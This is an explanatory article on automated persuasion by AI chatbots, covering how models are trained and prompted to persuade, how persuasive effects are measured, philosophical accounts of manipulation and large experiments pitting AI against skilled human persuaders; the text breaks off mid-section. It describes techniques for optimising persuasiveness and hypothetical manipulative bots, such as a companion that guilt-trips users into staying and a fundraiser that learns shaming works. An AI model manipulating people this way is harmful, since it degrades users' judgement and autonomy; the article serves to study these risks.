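# Automated persuasion by AI: incentives, regulation and effects on society

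## What automated persuasion is and why it is debated

Automated persuasion is the use of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to change people's beliefs, attitudes or actions through messages that the system composes itself. It usually happens in a text conversation. A charity, political campaign or shop gives a chatbot a goal, and when a member of the public starts typing, the chatbot argues for that goal and replies to whatever the person says. These chatbots run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge quantities of text to produce text of their own. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed.

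Researchers disagree about how much automated persuasion matters. In experiments with paid participants, a few minutes of conversation with an AI system can shift political opinions by several points on a 100-point scale. There is much less evidence of similar effects on people who did not sign up for a study, and much of the dispute is about whether the experimental results carry over to ordinary life.

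Two older technologies resemble automated persuasion. A recommendation algorithm, the software that orders the posts on Facebook or the programmes on a streaming service, can affect what people think, but it chooses among messages that already exist. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) describes such systems as prioritising the delivery of some content over other content. An AI-made advertisement is more similar because a model may write every word of it, but it cannot reply to a viewer who disagrees. A model that wrote and sent one-off messages unsupervised would still fit the definition above, but the ability to reply makes a measurable difference. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model. For the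 larger GPT-4.5, the gap was 52%.

Burtell and Woodside define their subject more widely, as any process by which AI systems change their users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intends it. One of their examples is LaMDA, a Google model that convinced one of the company's engineers in 2022 that it was sentient, which Google had not intended. Automated persuasion in the narrower sense requires someone who aims to persuade. It includes both honest argument and trickery, although scholars disagree about where to draw the line between persuasion and manipulation, which works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement.

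### How a language model becomes a persuader

A language model's ability to persuade starts with initial training, when a developer trains it to predict text across hundreds of billions of words or more. Some of that text is persuasive, and the model learns the style. It also learns an enormous number of facts and arguments, which may matter more. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on AI persuasion, gives the example of conspiracy theories: a model can draw on obscure variants of a theory and the usual rebuttals to them, while an ordinary conversation partner would probably know neither.

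After initial training, the model can continue a text but converses poorly. Post-training, the further training that shapes its behavior, teaches it to answer questions and stick to a topic. Ordinary post-training is enough for a model to argue a case on request, but a developer can also train for persuasion directly. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a person's opinion would move, given the conversation so far. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

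The next step is to give the model an instruction that names the goal. The simplest one in those experiments specified a stance on an issue and added "Be as persuasive as you can". *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) used a longer one, which told the chatbot to use simple language, show that it was listening, build rapport and anticipate counter-arguments. Whoever writes the instruction can make the same model argue the other side by reversing the stance, without any new training.

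The last step is the dialogue, in which the model can respond to each objection. Suppose it argues that a city should close its centre to private cars, and a shopkeeper objects that her customers drive. Its next message can discuss customers and parking near small shops, with figures that may or may not be accurate. If she then says that deliveries are the real problem, the model can address those next. It can do all this without wanting anything. Jones and Bergen trace persuasive behaviour to examples in the training data, rewards during later training, and instructions, which avoids having to settle whether a language model has intentions.

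### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

Asking people how persuasive a message seems is easy, but earlier research finds that their impressions rarely track whether it changes anyone's mind. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on such impressions in its risk assessment of its o1 model. A randomised experiment is a better way to measure persuasion.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual design for a persuasion experiment. Participants rate their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns each of them to a persuader or to a control conversation, here a chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. Afterwards they rate the statement again. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a later gap between them should come from the persuasion.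 The control conversation accounts for everything else that might change an answer, such as seeing the same question twice or chatting with an AI for a quarter of an hour.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Two hundred residents rate the statement "The city should close its centre to private cars". Half then talk to a chatbot that argues for closure, and the other half talk to a chatbot about gardening. The table gives each group's average rating.

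| Group | Before | After | One month later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasive conversation (100 people) | 45 | 56 | 51 |
| Control conversation (100 people) | 45 | 47 | 47 |
| Difference | 0 | 9 | 4 |

The persuasive effect is the average change that the conversation caused, measured against the control group. Here it is 56 minus 47, or 9 percentage points. The first group rose by 11 points, from 45 to 56, but 2 of those are subtracted because the control group rose by 2 points without hearing anything about cars. A month later, 4 of the 9 points remain, so retention, the share of the effect that is still measurable, is about 44%. That is slightly higher than the real figure for GPT-4o. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues could still detect between 36% and 42% of its effect after a month.

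Two hundred people would be far too few. Individual ratings on a divisive question might have a standard deviation of 30 points, so a simple comparison of two groups of 100 would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way, nearly as large as the effect. Real studies recruit thousands of participants and use the "before" ratings to remove some of the noise.

An average also doesn't show how the change is spread across the group. Nine points could mean that everyone moved by nine, or that a quarter of the group moved by 36 and the rest didn't move. "Percentage point" also has a second meaning when the outcome is yes or no. If 30 people in a hundred sign a petition after the persuasive conversation and 24 in a hundred sign after the control one, the effect is 6 percentage points, meaning six extra signatures per hundred people. For a campaign, that is quite different from a change of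 six points on an agreement scale.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

Everyone in these experiments sees the message because the researchers pay them to read it. Outside experiments, most people never see most political messages. The political scientist John Zaller's model of public opinion, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), treats persuasion as two steps, in which a person must receive a message before they can accept or reject it. Zaller later said that the book's key ideas, including this one, came from older studies.

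In the theory as described in *Testing the RAS Model*, a study of the 1988 Canadian election, reception depends mainly on how closely a person follows politics. Acceptance depends instead on whether the message fits the person's existing leanings, and in Zaller's account people resist a message that clashes with those leanings only if they know enough to notice the clash. People who pay close attention therefore receive more messages but are also better able to resist those that clash with their leanings.

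If one resident in fifty of the invented city ever talks to the chatbot, and those residents respond as the participants did, average opinion across the city moves by 9 divided by 50, or 0.18 points. Chen and colleagues criticize research on AI persuasion for concentrating on acceptance and mostly ignoring the cost of getting anyone to engage. Hackenburg and colleagues found in their 2025 paper that long conversations full of facts worked best, but they concede that it is unclear how many people would sit through one without a survey to complete. The problem of getting people to engage is probably the most important reason to be careful with the headline numbers from experiments. That reason could weaken, since hundreds of millions of people now open a chatbot every week by choice, and some of them ask it about politics.

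### How the concern arose

People worried about automated persuasion before there was evidence about it. In November 2020, when chatbots were still fairly crude, Kokotajlo (2020) posted *Persuasion Tools* on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, and labelled the essay speculation. It opened with another writer's prediction of systems that would take any conclusion and any target audience and return the most convincing arguments. Kokotajlo imagined chatbots that companies first tune to keep users talking and later retrain to change their views, and also "coaches" that would feed lines to a human persuader. He expected persuasion tools to improve slowly and defences to improve with them, leaving public reasoning worse off, though not massively.

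*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) is more systematic and draws heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman. Barnes agrees with sceptics that fears about persuasion on social media are probably overblown, and that evolution should have left humans hard to manipulate in a short encounter with someone they have no reason to trust. But Barnes argues that friends and partners do seem to change people's views, and that the supply of personal attention limits this kind of influence. An AI companion or assistant could provide unlimited attention.

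Barnes also thought persuasion unusually easy to train. Feedback arrives within minutes, and $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute test conversations. But Barnes acknowledged that what people say they believe right after a conversation may differ from what they believe and act on later.

In the essay, Barnes put numbers on all this but called them "very made-up". Barnes gave a 15% chance that, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, "highly competent" persuasion would become possible at least a year before AI systems capable of long-term strategic planning. To meet that standard, an AI would have to persuade people who had heard it may be lying, so that about half the time they came away trusting it more than any other source. Barnes gave a 30% chance each to an influential companion and an influential assistant. Experiments like those described above measure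 a much smaller effect, a shift of some points on a single policy question. Barnes judged the whole threat from persuasion to be perhaps ten times smaller than that from AI systems pursuing goals their makers never intended. Both essays raised the concern that persuasive AI would help ideologies lock in their followers.

Burtell and Woodside, writing in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, moved the discussion towards money and politics. They noted that a celebrity who endorses a product sends everyone the same message, whereas an AI companion could work paid recommendations into each user's own conversations, first about where to have dinner and later about whom to believe after a political debate. They expected those with money, data and technical staff to gain persuasive power. They also considered bans, labels that identify AI agents, truthful AI and legal action, and judged that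 none would be a complete remedy.

The arguments in these three works rested mostly on plausibility, as did those in some of the replies. In 2024, Jones and Bergen set out the sceptical case that AI may add little because advertisers, campaigners and governments have spent generations refining persuasion, and that its effects may cancel out if every side uses it.

### The argument in six premises

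Put together, the case for concern runs as follows.

1. AI systems can persuade people at or above the level of skilled humans.
2. The ability carries across purposes, so that a model that can argue for a policy can also sell a product or raise money.
3. Automated persuasion can reach many people cheaply.
4. Those who stand to gain from it will use it.
5. Law and safeguards will not contain it.
6. Wide use will shift power and harm public debate.

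The sections that follow test each premise separately, because strong evidence for the first is not by itself evidence for the third, and the argument needs all six. Someone who thought each premise was 80% likely and independent of the others would give the whole argument about a 26% chance of being right. The premises are surely not independent (more people will use a tool if it is cheaper and more effective), so that person's true figure would be higher, but going from "AI won the debate" to "AI will decide elections" still skips many steps. The argument can also fail in part. If reaching millions of voters turned out to be slow and expensive, AI could still matter a great deal where persuasion already happens one conversation at a time, as in sales and fundraising.

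## Persuasion, manipulation and the cases in between

An experiment on persuasion records how far opinions moved, so a nine-point shift counts the same whether the chatbot's evidence was sound or made up. Most people don't mind being persuaded by a good argument, but they object to some other methods, which are usually called "manipulation". Jones and Bergen use "persuasion" for fair and unfair methods alike, partly because a model told to change someone's opinion will probably use a mixture of both. Whether a given chatbot manipulates its users depends on how manipulation is defined, and philosophers disagree about the definition.

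### What makes influence manipulative

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three rough families: trickery, pressure and the bypassing of reason. Separating five ideas within these families helps in judging chatbots.

Some accounts of manipulation focus on deception. In *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), the political theorist Robert Goodin proposed that influence is manipulative if it deceives people and goes against what they would have wanted. Other writers widened this from false beliefs to faulty states of mind in general. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have a standard to meet (a belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation) and that a manipulator tries to make them fall short. On this view, a guilt trip can be manipulative even if every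 statement in it is true, because the guilt is excessive. For Claudia Mills (1995), a manipulator offers reasons they know are bad as if they were good. All these accounts have trouble explaining nagging. Many people would call it manipulation when a teenager asks for a new phone forty times, even though the teenager deceives nobody.

Another view is that manipulation bypasses reasoning. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest example if it worked as well as people imagine. Taken literally, this view excludes almost everything that people call manipulation, since lies and guilt trips work through the target's own deliberation. In Joseph Raz's looser version (1988), manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". But a looser definition can include too much. Blumenthal-Barby (2012) gives the example of graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which may give smokers no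 new information and still don't seem manipulative. Massimo Renzo (2025) tries to repair the idea by dropping "bypass". On his view, a manipulator uses a person's ability to respond to reasons, but in a way that makes them respond badly.

Joel Rudinow (1978) defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, and meant the second part to cover pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) describe a doctor who makes it clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it, but he takes it to stay on good terms with her. Nobody has lied to him, and he could have refused. Rudinow's definition covers more cases than most, but it leaves unclear what lying and pressure have in common. Noggle (2025) argues that both work by causing a mistake, either a faulty state of mind or a choice against one's better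 judgement.

Another account, perhaps the most popular among people who write about technology, defines manipulation as hidden influence. Alan Ware (1981) held that the targets of manipulation do not know or do not understand how someone is influencing them. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define it as influence that people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. The nagging teenager is a problem for this account too, as are most guilt trips, which are hard to miss. Radim Belohrad (2019) replies that manipulators hide their real intention, but the teenager's intention is also obvious.

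The last idea is that manipulation serves the influencer at the target's expense. Anne Barnhill (2014) includes part of this in her definition of manipulation as making people fall short of standards like Noggle's in ways that are typically not in their own interest. The word "typically" is needed because some manipulation is kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a friend who uses a manipulative tactic to keep a woman from going back to an abusive partner. She is better off for it, and she had already decided to leave. An honest method still seems preferable if one had been available, which is hard to explain if manipulation is wrong only when it harms someone.

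### Two attempts to adapt the idea to AI

Most of these accounts were written with human manipulators in mind. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), most of whose authors worked at Google DeepMind, instead defines persuasion and manipulation in terms of a model's output. It calls an output rationally persuasive if it is likely to change or reinforce what users believe, prefer or do by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. An output is manipulative if it is likely to do this by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the user's decision-making. The paper quotes the hidden-influence account with approval, but its final definition of manipulation includes neither secrecy nor intention. The definition is therefore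 easier to apply to a chatbot, whose intentions are disputed, and it can cover open emotional pressure.

El-Sayed and colleagues also separate harm in the process of persuasion from harm in the outcome. Rational persuasion does no harm as a process, but its outcome can still be harmful. Someone might follow good arguments for giving a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Manipulation harms people's autonomy even when the outcome is good. They concentrate on process because companies' content rules already deal mainly with outcomes, and because outcomes vary so much from person to person. Advice to count calories, for example, may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. El-Sayed and colleagues also expect bad processes to cause bad outcomes, since people with impaired judgement make worse choices.

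*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is an attempt to describe manipulation that no designer intended. It proposes four dimensions of manipulation and discusses how each could be measured.

*Incentives.* A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward during training. One way to check is to draw a diagram with arrows from the system's actions to its reward and look for a path through the user's state of mind. If a developer rewards a companion chatbot for long sessions, one such path runs from a sad message to the user's guilt, then to a longer session and the reward. An incentive doesn't prove that a system manipulates people, because the system may never have learned to exploit it. A system can also pick up manipulative habits from its training text without being rewarded for them.

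*Intent.* Here a system intends an effect if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective, a definition meant to exclude flukes. One test from the literature has three conditions: the system performed the action, it had alternatives, and according to its own model of the world, no alternative would have served its objective better. The third condition is hard to check because language models do not come with a readable model of the world. A more practical test is to change what the behaviour achieves and see whether the system adapts. If the companion stopped sending sad messages once they made sessions shorter, that would be evidence that it had sent them to prolong sessions.

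*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation. In their view, influence that people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. "Coercion" seems too strong for some of these cases, because someone who recognises a guilt trip, resents it and gives in anyway had other acceptable options.

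A natural definition of harm is that an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. Applying this definition requires knowing how they would have changed anyway and deciding which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues expect the argument over which changes are bad to be politically fraught, and for political opinions it almost certainly would be. Treating all intentional influence as manipulation would avoid that argument, but it would also count a tutoring program that makes pupils better at mathematics as manipulative.

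### Five test cases

The accounts come apart when one applies them to particular chatbots. Here are five invented ones.

- **One-sided facts.** A city hall information bot tells residents only true things about closing the centre to cars, and leaves out everything that counts against it.
- **Too fast to check.** A campaign's bot openly argues for the closure and makes dozens of factual claims in ten minutes, more than anyone could look up.
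- **Labelled sponsorship.** An assistant suggests a restaurant, describes it accurately and marks the suggestion as paid.
- **The clinging companion.** When a user says goodnight, a companion bot replies that it will be lonely and asks them to stay.
- **The unannounced debunker.** A bot chats with a man who believes in a conspiracy theory and gives him accurate evidence against it, without telling him that it aims to change his mind.

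The table applies the five ideas to these cases. The "Bypasses reasoning" column uses Raz's looser sense of the phrase, because under the literal sense every entry would be "no".

| Case | Deceives | Bypasses reasoning | Exploits a weakness | Hidden | At the user's expense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-sided facts | Yes, if the omissions mislead | No | No | Yes | Depends on what closure does to the user |
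| Too fast to check | Only if claims are false or misleading | Partly | Yes, limited time and attention | No | Depends on what closure does to the user |
| Labelled sponsorship | No | No | No | No, if the user notices the label | Only if it displaced a better choice |
| Clinging companion | Yes, if it has no such feelings | Yes | Yes, guilt or loneliness | The plea is open, its purpose may not be | Yes, if the user needed to leave |
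| Unannounced debunker | Not about the theory | No | No | Yes | No |

The two bottom rows are the most awkward for the hidden-influence account. In its simplest version, the debunker manipulates and the companion does not, but most people would probably say the reverse. A defender can reasonably answer that the companion's purpose is hidden if the user believes the plea comes from affection when it really comes from a target for session length, though this means the motive is hidden rather than the influence. Some real companions have had such targets. The makers of Xiaoice, a companion bot that began at Microsoft, built it to maximise the number of conversational turns per session. Burtell and Woodside report that it averages 23, compared with the nine that an in-house study found for text conversations between people. A company was therefore measuring something that such pleas would increase,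 though the figures don't show that Xiaoice pleads with anyone to stay. El-Sayed and colleagues list expressions of emotional dependence on the user among the features that can make a model persuasive. They argue that such displays always carry a risk of deception, because AI systems have no feelings or bonds to express.

The debunker is easier to defend on their definitions, since it provides trustworthy evidence and exploits nothing. Jones and Bergen cite a similar real experiment, in which language models were effective at reducing people's belief in conspiracy theories. Still, the man in the example may feel tricked when he learns what the conversation was for, and with some reason, since he might have argued harder or declined to talk if he had known. Announcing the purpose at the start would remove this objection, but it might make the debunker less persuasive.

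One-sided facts are the hardest of the five cases, and the most relevant to politics. Carroll and colleagues point out that true statements can mislead, as when someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane tells her about recent crashes. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the ways to alter how people see their choices. Yet a barrister also presents one-sided facts, and nobody is misled, because everyone in court knows whose side she is on and someone else argues the other. So whether one-sided facts are manipulative probably depends less on the facts than on the speaker's role. An information service run by city hall implies that it is giving the whole picture, whereas a bot that introduces itself as the campaign for closure does not.

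The fast bot resembles real persuasive chatbots more closely than the others do, since Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that conversations full of facts were the most persuasive. El-Sayed and colleagues do not discuss speed, but they say that an argument in a language or jargon the listener can't follow is not rational persuasion, however sound it is. A similar point seems to apply to an argument the listener has no time to check. Readers seldom check a textbook themselves, but other people have checked it, and readers can find out who they were. The fast bot composed its claims a moment ago for one person, so nobody else has had a chance to check them. The worry is fairly small if the claims are accurate, but if many are false, the bot's speed helps to conceal that.

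The labelled recommendation does best, which gives some support for labels. It would do worse if users overlooked the label, or if the assistant then argued for the restaurant as though it had compared the alternatives fairly.

### Whether an AI without intentions can manipulate

Many definitions of manipulation require an intention, and it is controversial whether language models have any. One view is therefore that a chatbot cannot manipulate anybody, but the people who built it or gave it instructions can, using it as their instrument. The best argument for this view is that a definition that doesn't require intention covers far too much. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), an essay for general readers, gives the example of Daniel, who is three months sober when he sees a stranger who looks like his former drinking partner and is overwhelmed by a desire to get drunk.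 The stranger has influenced Daniel's desires and bypassed his reasoning, but has obviously not manipulated him.

The essay nevertheless defends the opposite answer. In its example, an engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to show people videos that interest them, and measures interest by viewing time. The algorithm ends up showing extremist propaganda and gun advertisements to everyone, including users who find them repulsive but can't look away. The engineer never intended this. The algorithm differs from Daniel's stranger because it shows the videos partly because they keep people watching longer than they would rationally choose to, whereas the effect of the stranger's face on Daniel doesn't explain why it looks the way it does. On this view, a system manipulates people if its behaviour tends to bypass their reasoning and exists partly because of that tendency. Cardiff University's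 *Rethinking Manipulation* similarly suggests that online influence can be unintended without being an accident, because it has a function.

The second answer seems better for deciding which systems to worry about. A user kept up until three in the morning by a companion chatbot is just as badly off if the chatbot intended nothing. The first answer is still useful for assigning blame, and the two conflict less than they seem to in automated persuasion, where by definition somebody wants people persuaded. Suppose a charity tells a chatbot to raise as much money as possible, and the chatbot discovers that shaming people works. Nobody at the charity chose to shame people, but Marcia Baron (2014) argues that a person can manipulate by aiming to get others to do something while being reckless about the means, and that description fits the charity well. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes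 a similarly practical approach to the word "purposefully" in the European Union's AI law, treating intent as a systematic pattern of behaviour rather than human-like planning.

### The objection that there is no line to draw

Some philosophers think the search for a definition was a mistake. Felicia Ackerman (1995) listed features that people associate with manipulation, such as deceptiveness, pressure and shrewdness, and argued that none of them is necessary or sufficient. Shlomo Cohen (2025) identifies manipulation by its resemblance to typical examples, with no clear boundary, and adds that much of it is harmless, as when people calm each other's insecurities or get through awkward conversations. Among AI researchers, Jones and Bergen also say there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion, and give the selective use of facts as an example. El-Sayed and colleagues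 admit that their own distinction is hard to sustain in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame a client about his body in the same session.

This is a good objection to classifying every conversation as either manipulative or not, but some cases are still clear. Cohen's own scale runs from clear cases of manipulation to clear cases of its absence. A bot that pretends to be a doctor to sell pills is at one end, and a bot that sets out the evidence on both sides with references is at the other. A general definition is also not needed for every purpose. Barnhill suggested in 2022 that it often matters more to identify the particular feature people object to and ask whether that kind of influence is acceptable. Cass Sunstein (2025) makes a similar point about law, where an approximate definition that picks out the worst forms may be enough.

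The reply is limited because most commercial and political persuasion probably falls in the middle of the scale. A rule against pretending to be a doctor would not cover one-sided facts or friendly pressure. If a developer trains a model to be persuasive and penalises only the clear cases of manipulation, the model would probably make more use of whichever tactics in the middle are effective.

### What an outside observer could detect

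Barnhill's advice suggests looking for features one at a time, and some are much easier to see than others. Anyone with a transcript can count claims, check their accuracy, and look for threats, invented credentials or pleas made when a user tries to leave. Omissions are harder to find because the observer needs an independent list of the relevant facts. Unlabelled sponsorship may not appear in the transcript at all.

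Identifying a pattern requires many conversations, because a single guilt trip could be an accident of sampling. But if guilt trips appear whenever users say goodbye and disappear when the operator changes the instructions, chance is a poor explanation. Jones and Bergen draw this distinction for deception, which they call strategic when it depends on particular rewards or instructions. Outsiders can run some of these tests on any chatbot they can instruct themselves, but they generally need the company's cooperation to learn what it rewarded during training or told the model to do. Carroll and colleagues note that firms rarely let researchers study recommendation systems in use, since the findings might embarrass the firms.

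Secrecy is hard to measure. Researchers can ask users whether they noticed an attempt to influence them, but the question encourages people to say yes, and users may be wrong about how the system works. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that it sometimes misleads, as it would with the debunker. It is even harder to measure whether an influence bypassed someone's reasoning, because a changed rating on a scale looks the same either way. Harm is difficult to measure because people disagree about which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues suggest that companies with recommendation systems could avoid part of this disagreement by asking users what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on a service next month, and later asking whether they approve of how they have changed. The first question is more informative, since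 a user whom a chatbot has manipulated may well approve of the change.

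## How persuasive AI is in conversation, and why

The first premise in the case for concern is that AI systems can persuade people at least as well as skilled humans can. Most of the evidence comes from three large sets of experiments published since December 2025. One compares chatbots with each other, another tests them on voters during real election campaigns, and the most recent compares them with skilled human persuaders. All three measure opinions on a scale from 0 to 100.

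### Which chatbots persuade best

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues took place in Britain and used 19 language models, from small open-source ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. In each conversation, a model argued for a stance on one of 707 political issues. Hackenburg and Margetts (2025), in *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, report 76,977 adult participants and 91,000 conversations, but a set of reading notes on the paper, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, gives 42,357 participants. Both figures could be right if the larger one is a count of responses and many people took part more than once.

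The researchers varied a model's size, training and instructions separately. Size mattered less than many people had feared. Each tenfold increase in a model's computing power added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, according to Vargiu and Nai in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*. Post-training mattered more than size. *How do AI models persuade?*, an account by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which helped to run the study, compares two versions of the same frontier model released seven months apart. They differed only in post-training, but the gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the researchers' statistical model would predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power. At 1.6 points per tenfold increase, that is more than 3 points.

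Training models specifically to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive. It also made a small open-source model at least as persuasive as far larger frontier models, so an organisation can have a very persuasive system without owning one of the most advanced ones.

The researchers also tested eight rhetorical strategies by changing the model's instructions. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that opinions moved by about 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to provide plenty of facts and evidence raised this by 27%, to almost 11 points. No other strategy helped as much. The others included storytelling, moral reframing (arguing for a policy in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (listening at length and swapping personal experiences before making a case).

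Personalising the argument made little difference in these experiments, adding less than one point. Much of the worry about AI in politics has been about microtargeting, which means using personal data to send each person the message most likely to persuade them. A personal profile may add little because a chatbot can already respond to what people say during the conversation. The result may not hold for an assistant that can draw on years of someone's messages.

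Claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model made in a conversation, best explained the differences between models. Hackenburg and Margetts trace roughly half of the explainable variation in persuasiveness to it. Combining the most effective techniques produced much larger effects than the averages above. David Rand, who co-authored both this study and the election study below, says in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) that the most heavily optimised model produced a 25-point shift among people who had opposed its position.

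### Persuading voters before an election

People may have weak opinions on many of the 707 policy issues, but their views of candidates for national office should be harder to change. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this in experiments before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, published in *Nature* in 2025. Participants rated the two main candidates, then chatted with a bot that argued for one of them, for about six minutes in the American experiment. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the researchers told the bot to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and participants knew that it would try to persuade them. The table shows the effect on people who initially preferred the other candidate.

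| Country | Timing | Participants | Average shift | Switched voting intention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | About two months before the 2024 vote | 2,306 | 3.9 points towards Harris, 1.5 to 2.3 towards Trump | About 1 in 25 |
| Canada | Last week before the 2025 vote | 1,530 | About 10 points | About 1 in 10 |
| Poland | Last two weeks before the 2025 vote | 2,118 | About 10 points | About 1 in 10 |

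The range for Trump reflects different accounts of the result. Waldron gives 1.51 points. In Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, Gabriela Czarnek, a co-author of the study, gives 2.3 points for conversations about policy. Rand gives the figures on voting intentions in The Star's *Studies* (2025) and adds that an intention isn't a vote.

Even the American effect was about four times that of the political advertisements researchers had tested in 2016 and 2020. The comparison slightly favors the chatbot, because a six-minute conversation takes far more of a person's attention than a television spot, but it is fair for people who have already agreed to listen. The political scientist Lisa Argyle told Science News that the bots changed how warmly Americans felt about the opposing candidate but not about their own, which would explain why few of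 them switched.

The effect was probably smaller in the United States because most voters there had already made up their minds. Trump was running for the third time, and anyone who followed politics even casually had heard the arguments for and against him. In Canada, Mark Carney had become Liberal leader only the month before. Another experiment suggests that the topic explains the difference and that Americans are not especially resistant to chatbots. When 500 people discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics in Massachusetts, their opinions moved more than in any of the three elections, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. People who knew less about politics were also the easiest to persuade. This explanation for the smaller American effect is still a guess, since the three elections differed in many other ways, but it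 fits Zaller's view that people resist a message when they know enough to see that it conflicts with their leanings.

When the researchers stopped the bots from using facts and data, the bots' persuasive effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. Because the researchers controlled whether the bots used facts, this is stronger evidence than a correlation between facts and persuasion.

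### AI against skilled humans

Neither study shows whether a good human persuader would have done better. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues published a direct comparison of human and AI persuaders, which they later revised and extended. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. A website paired each participant with whichever persuader was free, without saying whether it was a human or an AI. In the first three experiments, the pair discussed one of ten British policy proposals for a median of 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were frontier models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were instructed to argue with information.

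The researchers made an effort to help the human persuaders compete with the AI. The table shows who these people were, what they received and how far they moved opinions compared with a control conversation.

| Persuaders | Who they were | Pay and preparation | Effect (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | £140 an hour, topics a week in advance, prizes up to £1,000 | 6.9 |
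| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants | £24 an hour, 3 hours of practice, prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people, including 4 world champions | £30 an hour, 8 hours of paid research, choice of topics, prizes up to £1,000 | 8.3 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI | Frontier models | None | About 12.9 |

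The AI models were more persuasive than every human group. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. No individual human seems to have been more persuasive than the AI models either. The researchers estimated 318 individual scores, counting the coached debaters twice, and the highest was 9.9 points. A rougher method put three people significantly ahead of AI, but with so many estimates, chance alone could produce about 16 such results.

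Some of the rules worked against the humans. They could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, but a real campaign would let its staff do both. The experiment also tested debaters and canvassers in a medium that most of them presumably don't work in. It establishes that current AI systems are better than skilled humans at live persuasion in text, which is a large part, but not all, of the first premise.

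#### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

Two further tests were attempts to close the gap. In the first, 43 debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to it, read its instructions, see how much each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written in their place at any moment. Afterwards their messages were 19% longer and contained 54% more fact-checkable claims, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.5 to a rise of 2.5. They were 6.0 points behind the AI conversations in the same experiment before coaching and 4.1 points behind after it.

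In the other test, the researchers made some of the AI persuaders wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep it to about the length of a debater's. A debater typically took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI without these limits wrote 294 words in less than a second. The limits eliminated the AI's lead over the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way.

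This tie isn't much comfort in practice, since nobody who wants to persuade people has a reason to slow their chatbot down, but it is useful evidence about what caused the full-speed AI's lead. The slowed AI used the same models with the same knowledge, and its conversations had as many turns, so better arguments or better manners alone can't account for that lead.

#### Raising money

The fourth experiment measured donations, since people can report a changed opinion on a survey without giving anything up. The researchers hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade participants to give the charity some or all of a £1 bonus. The researchers instructed Claude to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

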